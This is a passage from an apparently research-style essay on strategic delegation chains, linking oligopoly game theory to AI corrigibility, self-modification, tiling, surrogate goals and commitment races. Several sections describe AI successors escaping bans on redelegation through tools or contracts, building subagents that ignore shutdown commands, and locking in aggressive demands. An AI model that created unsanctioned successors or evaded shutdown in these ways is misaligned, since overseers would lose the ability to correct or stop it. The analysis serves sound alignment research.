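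Under price competition, a successor still has an incentive to delegate again, but it is weak. A price-setter that delegates alone raises its profit from 0.444 to 0.446, less than half a percent, while its rival's profit rises to 0.460. Each successor in turn can gain the same small percentage, measured by its own objective, by delegating again. In the market with identical goods and quantity competition, the corresponding gain was 12.5%.

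Forward trading reverses in the same way. *Softening Competition through Forward Trading* (Mahenc and Salanié, 2002) showed that price-setters buy their own output forward instead of selling it. A producer that has bought forward profits from a high price on the day of delivery, so its rival expects it to charge more and raises its own price too. By the paper's formula, each seller in the example with z = 1/2 would buy a seventh of its own output forward, and the price would be 0.727, the same as with one link on each side. The paper cites the alleged manipulation of the coffee market in 1977, which began when Brazil and El Salvador, two of the largest producers, bought coffee futures in New York.

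Quantity competition does not always make delegates aggressive either. Saglam also simulated firms that choose quantities while correctly expecting their rival to adjust, and firms that commit to a schedule of how much they will sell at each price. In both cases the firms overstated their costs, produced less and earned more, and consumers were worse off. Whether delegates become more or less aggressive depends on how each side expects the other to respond.

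Even with gentler successors, the price-setters earn less than they could by acting together. If the two sellers in the example acted as one, they would charge 1 and earn 0.5 each, but their chains stop at a price of 0.732. *Regular Equilibria and Negative Welfare Implications in Delegation Games* (Tajika, 2019) proves a general result of this kind for one round of delegation, without assuming linear demand. Each of two players with conflicting interests commits in advance to a rule for responding to the other. If small changes to these rules always shift the outcome smoothly, the players cannot end up at an outcome that is efficient for the two of them, because at least one could do better by committing to a slightly different rule.

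## What kind of successor would want to delegate again

In both the quantity market and the price-setting market, a successor usually gains by handing control on. Whether another kind of successor would keep control depends on that successor's goals.

### Successors bound to a rule

A seller under a binding order to sell 6 units hands control on only if the order requires this or leaves room for it.

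Orders often leave room for choice. The agent of Schelling's house-buying company may pay at most $16,000, but this limit does not determine what the agent should do below it. If the company also wants the agent to pay as little as possible, the agent is a strategic player again at every price under $16,000. If the seller would accept $14,000, the agent would have the same reason to send a deputy with a $14,000 limit as the company had to send the agent. The company would not object, because it also wants a low price. A problem arises when a successor has room to choose and an objective its builder does not share.

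### The best successor for a given objective

In the two-seller model, an agent with a bonus of b per unit acts as if the margin were 12 + b minus total output. Write A for 12 + b. The first agent has A = 12 and its aggressive successor has A = 15. If an agent can appoint one successor that will keep control, the earlier formula for the best bonus becomes

A′ = 1.5A − 3,

where A′ belongs to the successor. This holds as long as the counterpart still has sales to give up. The full map from an agent's objective to its best successor's objective has four parts.

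| The agent's A | Its best successor's A′ | Output the agent wants |
|---|---|---|
| 6 or less | any value up to 6, including its own | nothing |
| 6 to 18 | 1.5A − 3 | A − 6 |
| 18 to 24 | 24 | 12, just enough to drive out the counterpart |
| 24 or more | A | A/2, in a market it has to itself |

A fixed point of a map is a value that the map leaves unchanged. Here it is an objective whose holder does best by choosing a successor with the same objective. An agent at a fixed point already gets the best outcome that the counterpart's response rule allows, so no successor or chain of successors could get it a better one. The table has fixed points only at its two ends, among agents that sell nothing or have driven the counterpart out.

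Suppose an agent sells q units and considers selling one more. If it chooses its own quantity, it takes the counterpart's output as given. If it instead chooses a successor that will sell one more unit, the counterpart will sell half a unit less, which leaves the price 0.5 higher than if the counterpart's output had stayed fixed. On q units, this is worth q/2 to the agent. That gain is the whole motive for delegating, so whoever holds control stops wanting to delegate again only if they sell nothing or the counterpart has nothing left to cut.

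A timid successor does not solve the problem. Subtracting 6 from both sides of the formula gives A′ − 6 = 1.5(A − 6), so each link increases the objective's distance from the lower fixed point by 50%. An agent with A = 8 values each unit at 4 less than the market pays, and would sell very little. Its best successor has A = 9, the next four have 10.5, 12.75, 16.1 and 21.2, and the sixth reaches 24. The first agent's own chain reaches 24 in three links.

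The first agent earns no profit at either end. At A = 6 its side leaves the market to the counterpart, and at A = 24 it sells so much that the true margin is zero. So if a builder can only change how much its successor values a unit sold, no successor both earns the first agent a profit and prefers to keep control.

### Agents that judge a change by their present objective

An agent with a different objective will usually do worse by the present one, so it may seem odd that these agents change objectives at all. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) proved a theorem based on this idea in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. In their model, an agent acts on the world at each step and also chooses the utility function, or objective, it will have at the next step.

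Everitt and his co-authors give the example of a chess-playing program that discovers a bug through which it can replace its objective with one that gives every outcome the maximum score. What it does depends on how it values the future. If it scores the future by its future objective, it makes the change and stops trying to win at chess. If it scores the future by its present objective but doesn't consider how the change would affect its later moves, it is indifferent to the change. If it uses its present objective and does consider that effect, it keeps the objective, because its later self would otherwise play worse chess. They proved that an agent of this last kind makes only harmless changes, meaning that everything it later does is still optimal by its original objective.

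The sellers in the chain also judge a successor by their present objective and foresee how much it will sell, though they may be wrong about whether it will keep control. They delegate anyway because their market violates one of the theorem's assumptions. Everitt and colleagues assume that what an agent observes can depend on its actions in the world but not on its modifications to itself, whereas the counterpart in the two-seller model reacts to the appointment itself. If the first agent appoints its successor in secret, the assumption holds and the handover lowers the first agent's profit from 16 to 13.75, as the theorem would suggest.

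The theorem also covers only the situations that the agent actually reaches, so a modified agent may behave badly in situations that never come up. In a contest, those can be the important ones. The responder's delegate in Koçkesen and Ok's bargaining game is valuable because it would refuse a low offer, which is why it never receives one.

### When agents build successors like themselves

Research on "tiling", named for the way tiles repeat across a floor, examines which of an agent's properties persist when it can modify itself or build successors. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines tiling in terms of trust. One agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other agent, given the opportunity. A set of properties tiles if an agent that has them trusts its later selves, even when it could remove those properties.

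This is hard because an agent cannot work out everything its successor will do. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that a tool or successor has to be more capable than its builder to be worth building, and that it will meet situations its builder cannot understand. Demski and his co-authors therefore look for proofs in which the agent knows how its successor decides without knowing what it will decide.

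Demski and his co-authors begin with "updateless" agents, which do whatever they would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation they were in. One version chooses a complete plan for all situations at once. They assume that the world is fair, meaning that results depend only on the agent's outward behaviour and not on whether it modified itself to behave that way. For any plan that includes self-modification, another plan then gives the same outward behaviour and results without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Baumann makes a similar point about decoys, which an updateless agent could treat as seriously as its real goals without changing those goals.

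That proof involves little trust, because a single calculation fixes the whole plan. The main theorem in *Understanding Trust* concerns an updateless agent that decides one situation at a time. It rests on five assumptions:

- A self-modification fixes what the agent will do in exactly one other situation, and the action it fixes cannot be another self-modification.
- Modifying itself is worth as much to the agent as behaving the same way outwardly while knowing that it will take the fixed action anyway.
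- The agent expects its choice in the other situation to be worth at least as much as the best choice it could name now.
- The action that looks best in the other situation by itself also looks best in combination with the agent's best ordinary action here.
- The agent knows how it makes decisions.

Under these assumptions, the agent does not strictly prefer to modify itself, although it may be indifferent. Demski and colleagues call the limits on self-modification severe and compare the third assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, replaces that assumption with estimates whose errors average out towards zero as the agent learns.

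These theorems all concern a single decision-maker. A rival can appear only as part of the world the agent has beliefs about, and the fairness assumption restricts what kind of rival it can be. The counterpart in the two-seller model is unfair in this sense, because it yields to a successor that will sell 6 units but would not believe a first agent that planned to sell 6 units itself, though the outward behaviour is the same. If the counterpart could read a plan as easily as a contract, an updateless first agent could sell 6 units itself and earn 18 without any successor.

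Two such agents could still do badly against each other. If each plans to sell 6 units because it expects the other to yield, they sell 12 in total and earn nothing. The five assumptions allow this because they concern an agent's beliefs about its own choices and do not require it to be right about a rival. The first assumption also rules out the regress by stipulating that no modification can lead to another. The theorems therefore give a reason to expect faithful successors when nobody reacts to the handover, but they do not establish what happens in a contest where somebody does.

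### Building in an aversion to redelegation

The first agent might instead give its successor a dislike of handing control on, alongside the bonus of 3. The first successor gains 4.5 by redelegating, so a penalty of 5 would stop it. But if every quantity and every margin were ten times as large, the gain would be 450 and the same penalty would fail. The aversion must therefore outweigh the most the successor could gain in any contest it might enter, or take priority over all its other aims.

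It is also hard to define what the successor should dislike. If it must not appoint anyone, it could still install a pricing program that treats each unit as worth 7.5 more than the market pays, which would in effect be a second successor. Without any new agent or tool, it could also publicly sell 4.5 units forward to buyers who foresee the final price. As in Allaz and Vila's market, the forward sale would make it more aggressive, so it would sell 9 units in all and score 40.5, the same as if it redelegated. An effective ban therefore has to cover tools and contracts as well as subagents.

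Researchers who study "corrigible" AI systems, which accept correction and shutdown, have had the same difficulty with a different property. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) require that an agent build subagents and successors only if these also obey shutdown commands. In an example of what can go wrong otherwise, from *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), an agent can build a second assembly line for petrol cars and choose between two equally costly subagents to run it, only one of which stops on command. One version of the agent, designed to be indifferent to whether people press its own stop button, is also indifferent to which subagent it builds. An extra term in its objective corrects this but also gives it a weak incentive to lobby.

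A successor in a contest would want its subagents to escape the ban, since it would gain if they did. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, defines a property that should pass down the whole chain. A goal is "recursively corrigible" if it is corrigible and any agents it gives reason to create also have recursively corrigible goals. The definition refers to itself, so it covers the successors of successors. But Hudson assumes we already have a list of the actions that create agents without the property, and the pricing program and the forward sale show how hard it could be to draw up such a list for redelegation.

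A ban on further delegation can be useful without being perfect. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) shows that if an agent that creates further agents has learned its values accurately enough and plans well enough, the probability that it breaks a safety requirement stays below a limit. In the two-seller model, suppose the successor's aversion to delegating sometimes fails, and the counterpart always sees who ends up in control. If a failure leads to one further link, the first agent earns 13.5 instead of 18. Its average earnings still exceed the 16 it would earn by itself, provided the aversion fails less than four times in nine. If a failure sets off the whole chain and leaves the first agent with nothing, that threshold drops to one time in nine.

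A ban can also be too broad. Everitt and his co-authors note that some self-modifications are useful, such as rewriting code to run faster, and that it may be hard to write an objective that permits only those. The Center on Long-Term Risk imagines developers who forbid their AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could approve a change, the system could no longer adopt a surrogate goal. The developers could allow surrogate goals when nobody is left to ask, but the successor could interpret each such exception in its own favour.

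Soares and colleagues object to penalties for a more basic reason. A penalty leaves the motive in place, so the agent has reason to look for a way to get what it wants that the penalty does not cover. They compare adding a penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element, and they would rather build an agent that never has the incentive.

In the two-seller model the first agent can do this, according to a new calculation. It pays the successor 3 for each unit the successor sells, as before, plus 6 for each unit the counterpart sells. The successor cannot affect the counterpart's output when it chooses its own quantity, so the second payment does not change that choice. It still sells 6 units when the counterpart sells 3, and would still sell 5.5 if the counterpart sold 4. But if it considers appointing someone who will sell one more unit, it expects to gain 3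 for that unit and lose 3 because the counterpart will sell half a unit less. These amounts cancel, so the decision to appoint depends only on the true profit. The successor keeps control because it scores 54 by doing so, compared with 49.5 if it appoints a seller of 9 units.

This successor is as aggressive in the market as the original one, but it judges any further handover exactly as the first agent would. In effect, it has the aversion that Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström wanted for their paperclip system. The payment also removes the motive for forward sales and pricing programs, so nobody has to define redelegation. But the first agent must know how the counterpart responds. The payments cancel because this counterpart gives up half a unit for each unit it faces. A rival with its own successors would give up more, and the figure of 6 would then be wrong.

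### Surrogate goals and the successors that must keep them

The aggressive seller's bonus operates in a single contest, but a surrogate goal has to last as long as anyone might make threats, so every later successor must keep it or replace it with something equally harmless. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann named it in 2017.

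Invented figures show what Alice, who adopted an aversion to a certain platinum sphere, would want her successor to care about. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone will carry out a threat against her. Her death is a loss of 100 under both her original objective and her present one. The sphere is a loss of 101 under her present objective only, so threateners threaten her with the sphere instead of death. Assume that neither the chance of a threat nor her willingness to give in depends on the target.

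| What Alice does next | Target of threats | Expected loss by her original objective | Expected loss by her present objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the sphere as the decoy | the sphere | 0 | 10.1 |
| Gives her successor a new decoy | the new decoy | 0 | 0 |
| Leaves the sphere out of her successor's objective | her life | 10 | 10 |

Deleting the decoy, as Yudkowsky expected an agent to do, gains Alice only 0.1 in this example, because she still values her life. Deleting it would be attractive if the threats disappeared along with the decoy. Otherwise she does much better by adding a new decoy, which saves her the full 10.1.

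Her successor then has the same motive to delegate. The successor must mind when someone carries out a threat against the decoy, or it would have no reason to give in as often as before. Because it minds, it would gain from delegating again with another decoy that spares it the loss, so no surrogate goal is a fixed point. In the market, the gain from redelegating disappeared once the counterpart had left, but here it lasts as long as the threats do.

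A series of decoys could still end badly for the original Alice if threateners stopped believing in them. Baumann, in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, notes that people often infer what an agent values from how it behaves, while a good surrogate goal should hardly affect behavior when nobody is making threats. Threateners therefore start with little evidence that an agent cares about a new decoy. A threatener who doubts it can threaten the sphere instead, if Alice's successor still cares about the sphere. But if each successor has dropped the previous decoy, the obvious target is Alice's life.

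One way out is to give the successor a rule in place of a goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that an agent need not change its preferences in general. It need only be as likely to give in to a threat against the decoy as to an equally credible threat against its real goals, when carrying out either would be about equally burdensome for the threatener. An agent bound to this rule would not mind the sphere and would not need another decoy. But it would have a reason to abandon the rule, because its own objective would not suffer if it refused a threat and someone made the sphere. The Center also worries that an agent with no stake in the threats may set its side's bargaining demands too high, so the surrogate goal may have to come before any other commitment.

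In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested both approaches with language models. In their example, someone threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking a business unless it leaves a market. The owner wants the business's AI agent to react the same way to a threat to burn $100, which would hurt only the threatener. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money, and compared the responses.

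Explaining the surrogate goal in the prompt worked much less well than two other methods. The first was to train a model on examples so that it answered both kinds of threat alike. In the second, a program sent the model three separate requests. The model first decided whether a message contained a threat to burn money, then rewrote it as the corresponding ordinary threat, and finally answered the rewritten version without any mention of surrogate goals. Both methods were about equally good at making the responses to the two kinds of threat match, but the three-step method had the fewest side effects on other tasks. All the training used GPT-3.5, which is now an old model.

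Oesterheld and colleagues kept the last step separate partly because a model that knew the threat was harmless to the owner might be less inclined to give in. So the model that answers in the three-step system does not have the surrogate goal, and the program around it supplies the commitment. If that system passed a negotiation to a subagent that read the original message, the subagent would have no reason to treat burned money as a loss. A copy of the trained model would keep the changed responses, but a successor trained from scratch would not. With either method, whoever builds a new agent has to put the surrogate goal in again.

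## What counterparts do when they foresee further handovers

A counterpart responds to the last successor it expects to face, so a successor that is free to delegate again does little to commit its builder. In Schelling's example, the house-buying company gains because the seller believes the company's agent cannot pay more than $16,000. If the agent could send a deputy with a limit of $20,000, the seller would turn down $16,000 and wait for the deputy.

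The two-seller model works the same way. If everyone knows that a successor with a bonus of 3 will build another successor, the counterpart expects the next seller to sell 9 units and sells 1.5 units instead of 3. The first successor's objective matters only because it determines the next seller.

When only one side can delegate, a first agent that knows the length of the chain can still earn 18 by building a faithful successor and leaving the distortion to the last link. Staying open to further handovers becomes a disadvantage when the counterpart can appoint successors too, because the counterpart can then bind itself while the first agent's side is still undecided.

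### Open and closed successors in the two-seller model

Suppose each first agent begins by deciding, in view of the other, whether its successor will be closed (unable to build another) or open (able to build exactly one more). Both agents then choose their successors' bonuses at the same time. Any open successor next builds a closed one, and the final sellers choose quantities. The payoffs below are new calculations from the model.

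If both successors are closed, each has a bonus of 2.4 and each first agent earns 11.52. If both are open, there are two links on each side and each first agent earns 8.82. That leaves the case of one closed and one open successor. Let k be the closed successor's bonus. If the other side sells q units, the closed successor sells (12 + k − q)/2, and nothing can change that rule any more. The first agent on the open side does best with a faithful successor, as in a one-sided chain, and the faithful successor picks its favourite point on the rule. Its profit is

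q × (12 − k − q) / 2,

which is largest at q = 6 − k/2. The closed side then sells 3 + 3k/4 units, the true margin is 3 − k/4, and the closed side's first agent earns

(3 + 3k/4) × (3 − k/4).

This is largest at k = 4. The closed side sells 6 units at a margin of 2 and earns 12, while the open side sells 4 units and earns 8.

The closed side has become the leader because its objective was settled first. If it sells one more unit, the open side, which still has an appointment to make, sells two thirds of a unit less, whereas a closed rival would sell only half a unit less. The first agent that closes its successor therefore gains by making that successor more aggressive.

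| | Rival's successor is closed | Rival's successor is open |
|---|---|---|
| **Own successor is closed** | 11.52 (rival 11.52) | 12 (rival 8) |
| **Own successor is open** | 8 (rival 12) | 8.82 (rival 8.82) |

A first agent does better by closing its successor, whatever the other side does. It earns 11.52 instead of 8 against a closed rival, and 12 instead of 8.82 against an open one. So if both first agents can close their successors, both will, and each chain ends after one link. Both agents still earn less than the 16 each would make if neither delegated.

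The advantage of closing a successor depends on the rival seeing the closure. If a closed rival's bonus stays at 2.4, the first agent earns 11.52 with either kind of successor, because a faithful open successor picks the same point on the rival's rule as the first agent would. The first agent's earnings fall from 11.52 to 8 only because the rival raises its own successor's bonus from 2.4 to 4 when it sees that the first agent's successor is open. A first agent that closed its successor in secret would face the same bonus of 4 and also earn 8.

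Planning a longer chain of handovers doesn't help the open side either. Once the rival's closed successor is in place, only the open side is still delegating, and its first agent earns 8 no matter how many more handovers it knows will follow.

### When a longer chain pays

Koray and Sertel proved that each owner has an incentive to lengthen its chain of delegates. This is compatible with the table because the effect of an extra link depends on where it goes. Suppose each side starts with one link, and one first agent appoints an additional successor before its rival has appointed anyone. By another new calculation, the first agent gives this early successor a bonus of 1. The early successor then builds the final seller at the same moment as the rival builds its own. The side with the longer chain sells 6 units and earns 12, while the rival sells 4 and earns 8. The extra link at the front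 makes its side the leader. The open successor in the table instead adds a link at the end, after the rival has bound itself.

A successor would gain one eighth in its score by redelegating if the rival's bonus stayed fixed. The table instead lets the rival's bonus adjust and measures the first agent's profit. The two results are compatible, since the successor's wish to hand control on is the reason its builder would like to prevent it from doing so.

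In models where firms choose quantities in turn, the later mover does better. In the two-firm case of *Strategic delegation in a sequential model with multiple stages*, the owners sign public contracts at the same time and the managers then choose quantities one after the other. With the numbers of the two-seller model, the firm that chooses its quantity first earns 8 and the other earns 12. This does not show that binding oneself early is a mistake, because the second manager already has a fixed, public contract, with a bonus of 4, when the first manager chooses. The first manager is in the position of the open successor, choosing a point on the response rule of a rival whose objective can no longer change.

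Kim and Kwon (2017), in *Strategic delegation and second mover advantage in duopoly*, vary the order in which firms sign managers' contracts separately from the order in which they choose quantities. If the firm that chooses its quantity first also signs its contract first, it earns 9 and its rival earns 6.75. In terms of handovers, an open successor is worth a little if the rival sees it before appointing its own. The first agent gives the open successor a bonus of 1.5, and the rival responds with a closed successor whose bonus is 3 instead of 4. If one firm signs its contract and chooses its quantity before the other acts, it earns the full 18, and neither owner distorts its manager's objective.

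Kim and Kwon also found that these advantages reverse when firms compete in prices, and so does the choice between open and closed successors. In the earlier example of two price-setters with partly interchangeable goods (z = 1/2), an open successor earns its first agent 0.4640 whichever kind the rival has, and a closed one earns 0.4628. The side that binds itself first commits to a slightly higher price, and the open side undercuts it. A price-setter therefore has a reason to leave its successor open, though the gain is only about 0.25%.

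### Commitments the counterpart cannot see clearly

So far the counterpart has seen every appointment. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, argued that contracts outsiders cannot see do not change the Nash equilibrium outcomes, those in which each party's strategy is a best reply to the others', if two conditions hold. Everyone must know that some contract would solve the ordinary problems of hiring an agent, and the agent must have the same preferences over income and effort as the employer. As with the secret appointment in the two-seller model, a counterpart that cannot see the contract does not adjust to it, so the employer gains nothing from an agent with a different objective.

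In a chain of handovers, this stops the regress at the last one the counterpart can see. Suppose the counterpart sees the first successor, with its bonus of 3, but cannot see whether that successor delegates again. If the counterpart expected a hidden delegate to sell 9 units and cut its own sales to 1.5, the first successor's best output would be 6.75, so it would have no reason to appoint a delegate that sells 9. The only expectation that comes true is that the successor sells 6 units and the counterpart sells 3. A secret handover gains the successor nothing, and the first agent keeps its 18. A first agent that cannot forbid redelegation could protect itself almost as well by ensuring that outsiders cannot observe it.

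Katz added that the two conditions typically fail in practice. When they do, terms that an employer writes only to motivate an agent or share risk can also commit the agent, even if outsiders never read them.

*Commitment and Observability in Games* (Bagwell, 1995) shows that a commitment can lose its entire effect if the second mover sees the first mover's choice with some error. Suppose the counterpart is sure that the first agent will appoint a successor with a bonus of 3, but occasionally misreads contracts. If it reads a bonus of zero, it will assume it has misread the contract and still sell 3 units. The first agent can then appoint an ordinary seller, sell 4.5 units and earn 20.25. The counterpart can foresee this, so it cannot be sure of the bonus of 3. The only predictable outcome is that each side sells 4 units.

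That argument assumes the counterpart is certain what to expect. *Strategic delegation in a sequential model with multiple stages* reviews later work in which commitment regains some force because the first mover chooses at random or has private information. It also reports Vardy's (2004) finding that the first mover's advantage disappears if observing its move has any cost at all for the second mover, since a second mover that is sure what it would find will not incur that cost.

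Fershtman and Kalai obtained a more favourable result for contracts that the counterpart sometimes reads accurately. A new calculation in the two-seller model shows why this differs from misreading. In it, the successor is under a binding order to sell a fixed quantity. The counterpart reads the order correctly half the time, and otherwise knows that it has not read it. The first agent orders 4.8 units, the counterpart sells 3.6, and the first agent earns 17.28, nearly two thirds of the way from 16 to 18. Unlike in the misreading case, the counterpart never has to wonder whether it has misread a surprising order.

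Koçkesen and Ok studied a common intermediate case, in which the counterpart knows it faces a delegate but cannot see the delegate's contract. In their bargaining game, a high offer is sure to earn the proposer $1, and a low offer earns $5 if the delegate accepts it. The proposer should therefore make the low offer only if it thinks the chance that the contract rewards acceptance is more than one in five. But a responder who would accept the low offer itself has no reason to pay a delegate to accept it. A proposer who realizes this will conclude that the contract rewards refusal, and will make the high offer.

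Koçkesen and Ok proved a general version for games in which the players take turns. If the original game has another Nash equilibrium that the delegating side prefers, and in which the counterpart always responds sensibly, then under this kind of reasoning that side will delegate as long as the cost is low. This does not make hidden contracts useful in the two-seller model, where 4 units each is the only equilibrium. In bargaining, though, a counterpart who sees a successor pay to appoint a deputy could conclude from that alone that the deputy is tougher.

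Public disclosure may not be enough to let a counterpart foresee the next handover. In many countries listed companies must publish what they pay their managers, and some economists take this as evidence that rivals can observe incentive contracts. Katz objected that companies announce the amounts paid but keep the rule that determined them private. A counterpart needs that rule to predict whom a successor will appoint.

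### Renegotiation as a relative of redelegation

Economists have studied the renegotiation of a delegate's contract, which is similar to redelegation because the counterpart sees one arrangement and may end up facing another. But in the two-seller model, the first agent wants to renegotiate to make the seller less aggressive once the counterpart has settled on its output, while the successor wants to redelegate to a more aggressive seller before then. Renegotiation also requires both the first agent and its successor to agree, whereas an open successor can redelegate alone.

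*Delegation with Incomplete and Renegotiable Contracts* (Gerratana and Koçkesen, 2008) explains why easy renegotiation destroys commitment when the counterpart moves first. A delegate is useful because it would do things that leave its own side worse off, such as refuse a low offer. But if a low offer arrives, the delegate and its employer can both gain by signing a new contract under which the delegate accepts it. A proposer who foresees this makes the low offer.

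The commitment can survive if the employer cannot see what the counterpart has done. In one example, the counterpart is a proposer who makes an offer, and the employer is a responder whose delegate accepts or refuses it. A low offer gives the responder's side 1, a high offer gives it 2, and a refusal gives it nothing. The delegate collects this money and owes the responder 2 after accepting an offer, or 0.5 after refusing one. The delegate would lose 1 by accepting a low offer and 0.5 by refusing it, so it refuses. It accepts a high offer and breaks even. After a low offer, the delegate and the responder would both prefer a new contract under which the delegate accepts and hands over 0.75. But the responder sees only the delegate's actions, and a delegate with a high offer would also claim the offer was low to keep more money. The responder therefore still insists on 2 for an acceptance,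 and the proposer makes the high offer because the delegate would refuse a low one.

This protection fails if the delegate can propose something that the employer would accept without knowing the facts. Gerratana and Koçkesen show this with two players who want to meet but prefer different places. The second player would like a delegate that always goes to the second player's favourite place. The contract that achieves this makes the delegate pay the employer 2 for going there and at least 3 for going elsewhere. If the first player has already gone elsewhere, the delegate can offer to pay a flat 2.5 instead. That is more than the 2 the employer expected, so it agrees without knowing what the first player did. The delegate then joins the first player and has a net loss of 1.5 instead of 2.

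Gerratana and Kockesen's later paper, *Commitment without reputation* (2015), works out which strategies can survive renegotiation when one player has private information. An entry game from their slides, *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts under Asymmetric Information*, shows how renegotiation limits commitment. Only the incumbent knows its costs, and it signs a contract with a third party to make itself fight any entrant. If the contract cannot change, the incumbent can commit to fighting whether its costs are high or low. If the incumbent and the third party can renegotiate, a high-cost incumbent must make room for the entrant. The entrant loses 1 if the incumbent fights and gains 2 otherwise, so a renegotiable contract can keep it out only if the chance of low costs is at least two thirds.

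Other obstacles to renegotiation preserve some commitment. In *Delegated Bargaining and Renegotiation*, Bester and Sákovics model a seller whose intermediary can break off talks with a buyer to renegotiate its own contract. Renegotiating takes time, so part of the commitment survives, and the seller always gains from delegating if everyone is patient enough. In *Competing Vertical Structures*, Caillaud, Jullien and Picard (1995) study public contracts that the parties can secretly rewrite. Whether the announced contracts still commit anyone depends on how each agent's best action changes with the rival's, and on whether the rival's actions help or hurt the employer, so a result for one market may not hold in another.

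Corts and Neher (2003) found in *Credible Delegation* that a firm can commit itself through hidden or renegotiable contracts only if it delegates to several agent firms with separate owners. Each agent firm limits the contracts it will accept because the others' contracts may change. A first agent worried about redelegation might likewise divide control among several independent successors, so that none of them could hand over control of the whole side. Corts and Neher did not study that case, and each successor could still redelegate its own share.

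Attar et al. (2026) design a contract that achieves the full-commitment outcome even though nobody can rule out renegotiation. The contract gives the agent private signals that let it punish an employer who proposes a change, and existing smart-contract techniques could implement it without an outside enforcer. However, their setting has no counterpart watching from outside. A successor that wants to delegate again also makes no proposal to anyone, so nothing would trigger the punishment.

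### Refusing some of the time

In bargaining, counterparts may resist a committed successor instead of adjusting to it. Kokotajlo warned in *The Commitment Races problem* that the advantage of committing first can lead agents to commit before they have thought carefully. He imagined two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullying severely. They use different formulas for a fair division, so each regards the other's reasonable demand as bullying, and they go to war when they meet.

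Yudkowsky replied that such races occur only between agents that respond foolishly to commitments. Suppose a proposer and a responder are dividing 10, both get nothing if the responder refuses, and the responder thinks 5 each is fair. If the proposer demands 6, the responder accepts with a probability just under 5/6. The proposer then gets slightly less than 5 on average, however early it committed to the demand. It would do better to demand 5, which the responder would always accept.

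The same rule can cover any larger demand by accepting it with a probability just under 5 divided by the demand.

| Demand | Chance of acceptance | Demander's average | Responder's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | certain | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | just under 83% | just under 5 | 3.33 |
| 7 | just under 71% | just under 5 | 2.14 |
| 8 | just under 63% | just under 5 | 1.25 |

A first agent gains nothing by building a successor that demands 6, and replacing that successor with one that demands 7 gains nothing either. Since no handover brings a gain, a first agent that cares only about its share and expects this response has no reason to start the chain.

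However, the responder must be willing to follow the rule when the demand arrives. If the demand is for 7, accepting gives the responder 3 for certain, while following the rule gives it only 2.14 on average. An agent that always takes the best available option would accept. The responder therefore needs its own commitment to refuse when the rule says so, or a way of deciding that does not reconsider the rule at each demand.

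A few counterparts who always give in can also undo the deterrent. If one in ten does so and the rest follow the rule, a demand for 7 earns about 5.2, which makes the tougher successor worth building again. To remove that gain, the others would have to accept the demand no more than 68% of the time. So how often the others should refuse depends on how many counterparts who always give in the builder expects to meet.

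A successor with an altered objective may also be harder to deter. Suppose it scores a deal by how far its share exceeds 3, and scores a breakdown as zero. A demand for 5 gives it a score of 2. A demand for 7, accepted 5/7 of the time, gives it an average of 2.86, so it will press for more, itself or through a tougher deputy. To deter it, the counterpart would have to refuse the higher demand half the time. The counterpart could work out that rate only if it knew the successor's objective. Refusals matched to the first agent's objective remove the motive for the first handover, but they may not stop an existing successor from demanding more.

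The rule also depends on both parties having roughly the same idea of fairness. If the demander sincerely believes it is due 6, while the responder thinks equal shares are fair, the deal fails one time in six even though neither is trying to exploit the other. That is far better than the war in Kokotajlo's example. But the chance of failure grows with the disagreement, and a sincere demand for 8 fails three times in eight.

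DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, argues that the rule is incomplete even setting aside the disagreement about fairness. The rule works if almost everyone capable of high-stakes bargaining adopts it, or if the other party chooses its demand as a best response to it. But an agent that follows the rule refuses to adapt its policy to the other party's demands, to avoid being exploited, and the other party may refuse to adapt for the same reason. The other party may commit to demanding 7 from everyone, expecting most to give in. When it meets an agent that follows the rule, the deal fails two times in seven. DiGiovanni does not expect such demands to be the norm, since more agents will accept a fair demand, but sees no strong reason to think that all capable agents will decide in the same way.

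### Two successors that each demand 60%

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's example, two AI systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60% before seeing the other's demand, so neither can respond to it. Refusing some of the time doesn't help a successor that is already bound, so a counterpart has to act on what it foresees before the lock-in.

Some invented payoffs show how much foresight is needed. Suppose the resource is worth 10. If both systems lock in 60%, they fight and get nothing. If only one does, it gets 6 and the other takes the remaining 4. If neither does, they split the resource equally. Let p be the chance that the other system locks in. Locking in earns 6(1 − p) on average, and staying flexible earns 4p + 5(1 − p), or 5 − p. Locking in is therefore better only if p is below one fifth. If each system locks in with probability one fifth, neither can do better by changing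 its own probability. They fight 4% of the time and earn 4.8 each on average.

Closing is the best choice here only if the other side stays flexible, whereas in the quantity market it was best whatever the rival did. Two closed successors get nothing here, but in the quantity market they still earned 11.52 each. Using an open successor, which could hand control to one that asks for less, does not solve the problem, because it gives the counterpart a reason to hold out for 60% itself, just as a revocable demand does.

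The Center's proposed remedy keeps the demands and makes the fight less destructive. In one version, the parties bargain as they otherwise would, but if bargaining fails, they honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. Suppose this leaves each system with 2 when their demands clash. If each still locks with a probability of one fifth, the average payoff rises from 4.8 to 4.88. But a milder clash makes locking more attractive, so it is now the better choice whenever the other system's probability of locking is below one third. If both systems adjust, each locks with a probability of one third, and the average payoff falls to 4.67, below the original 4.8.

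The Center compares this danger to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. A counterpart that foresees the danger will agree to the simulated war only if its agreement does not lead the other side to demand more. Under this condition, which the Center calls "participation independence", an agent must make the same demands as it would have if its counterpart had refused to take part. Checking this means verifying what the agent would have demanded in a situation that never arose. DiGiovanni warns that this may be harder to make credible than an ordinary commitment.

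## When the first agent foresees the chain

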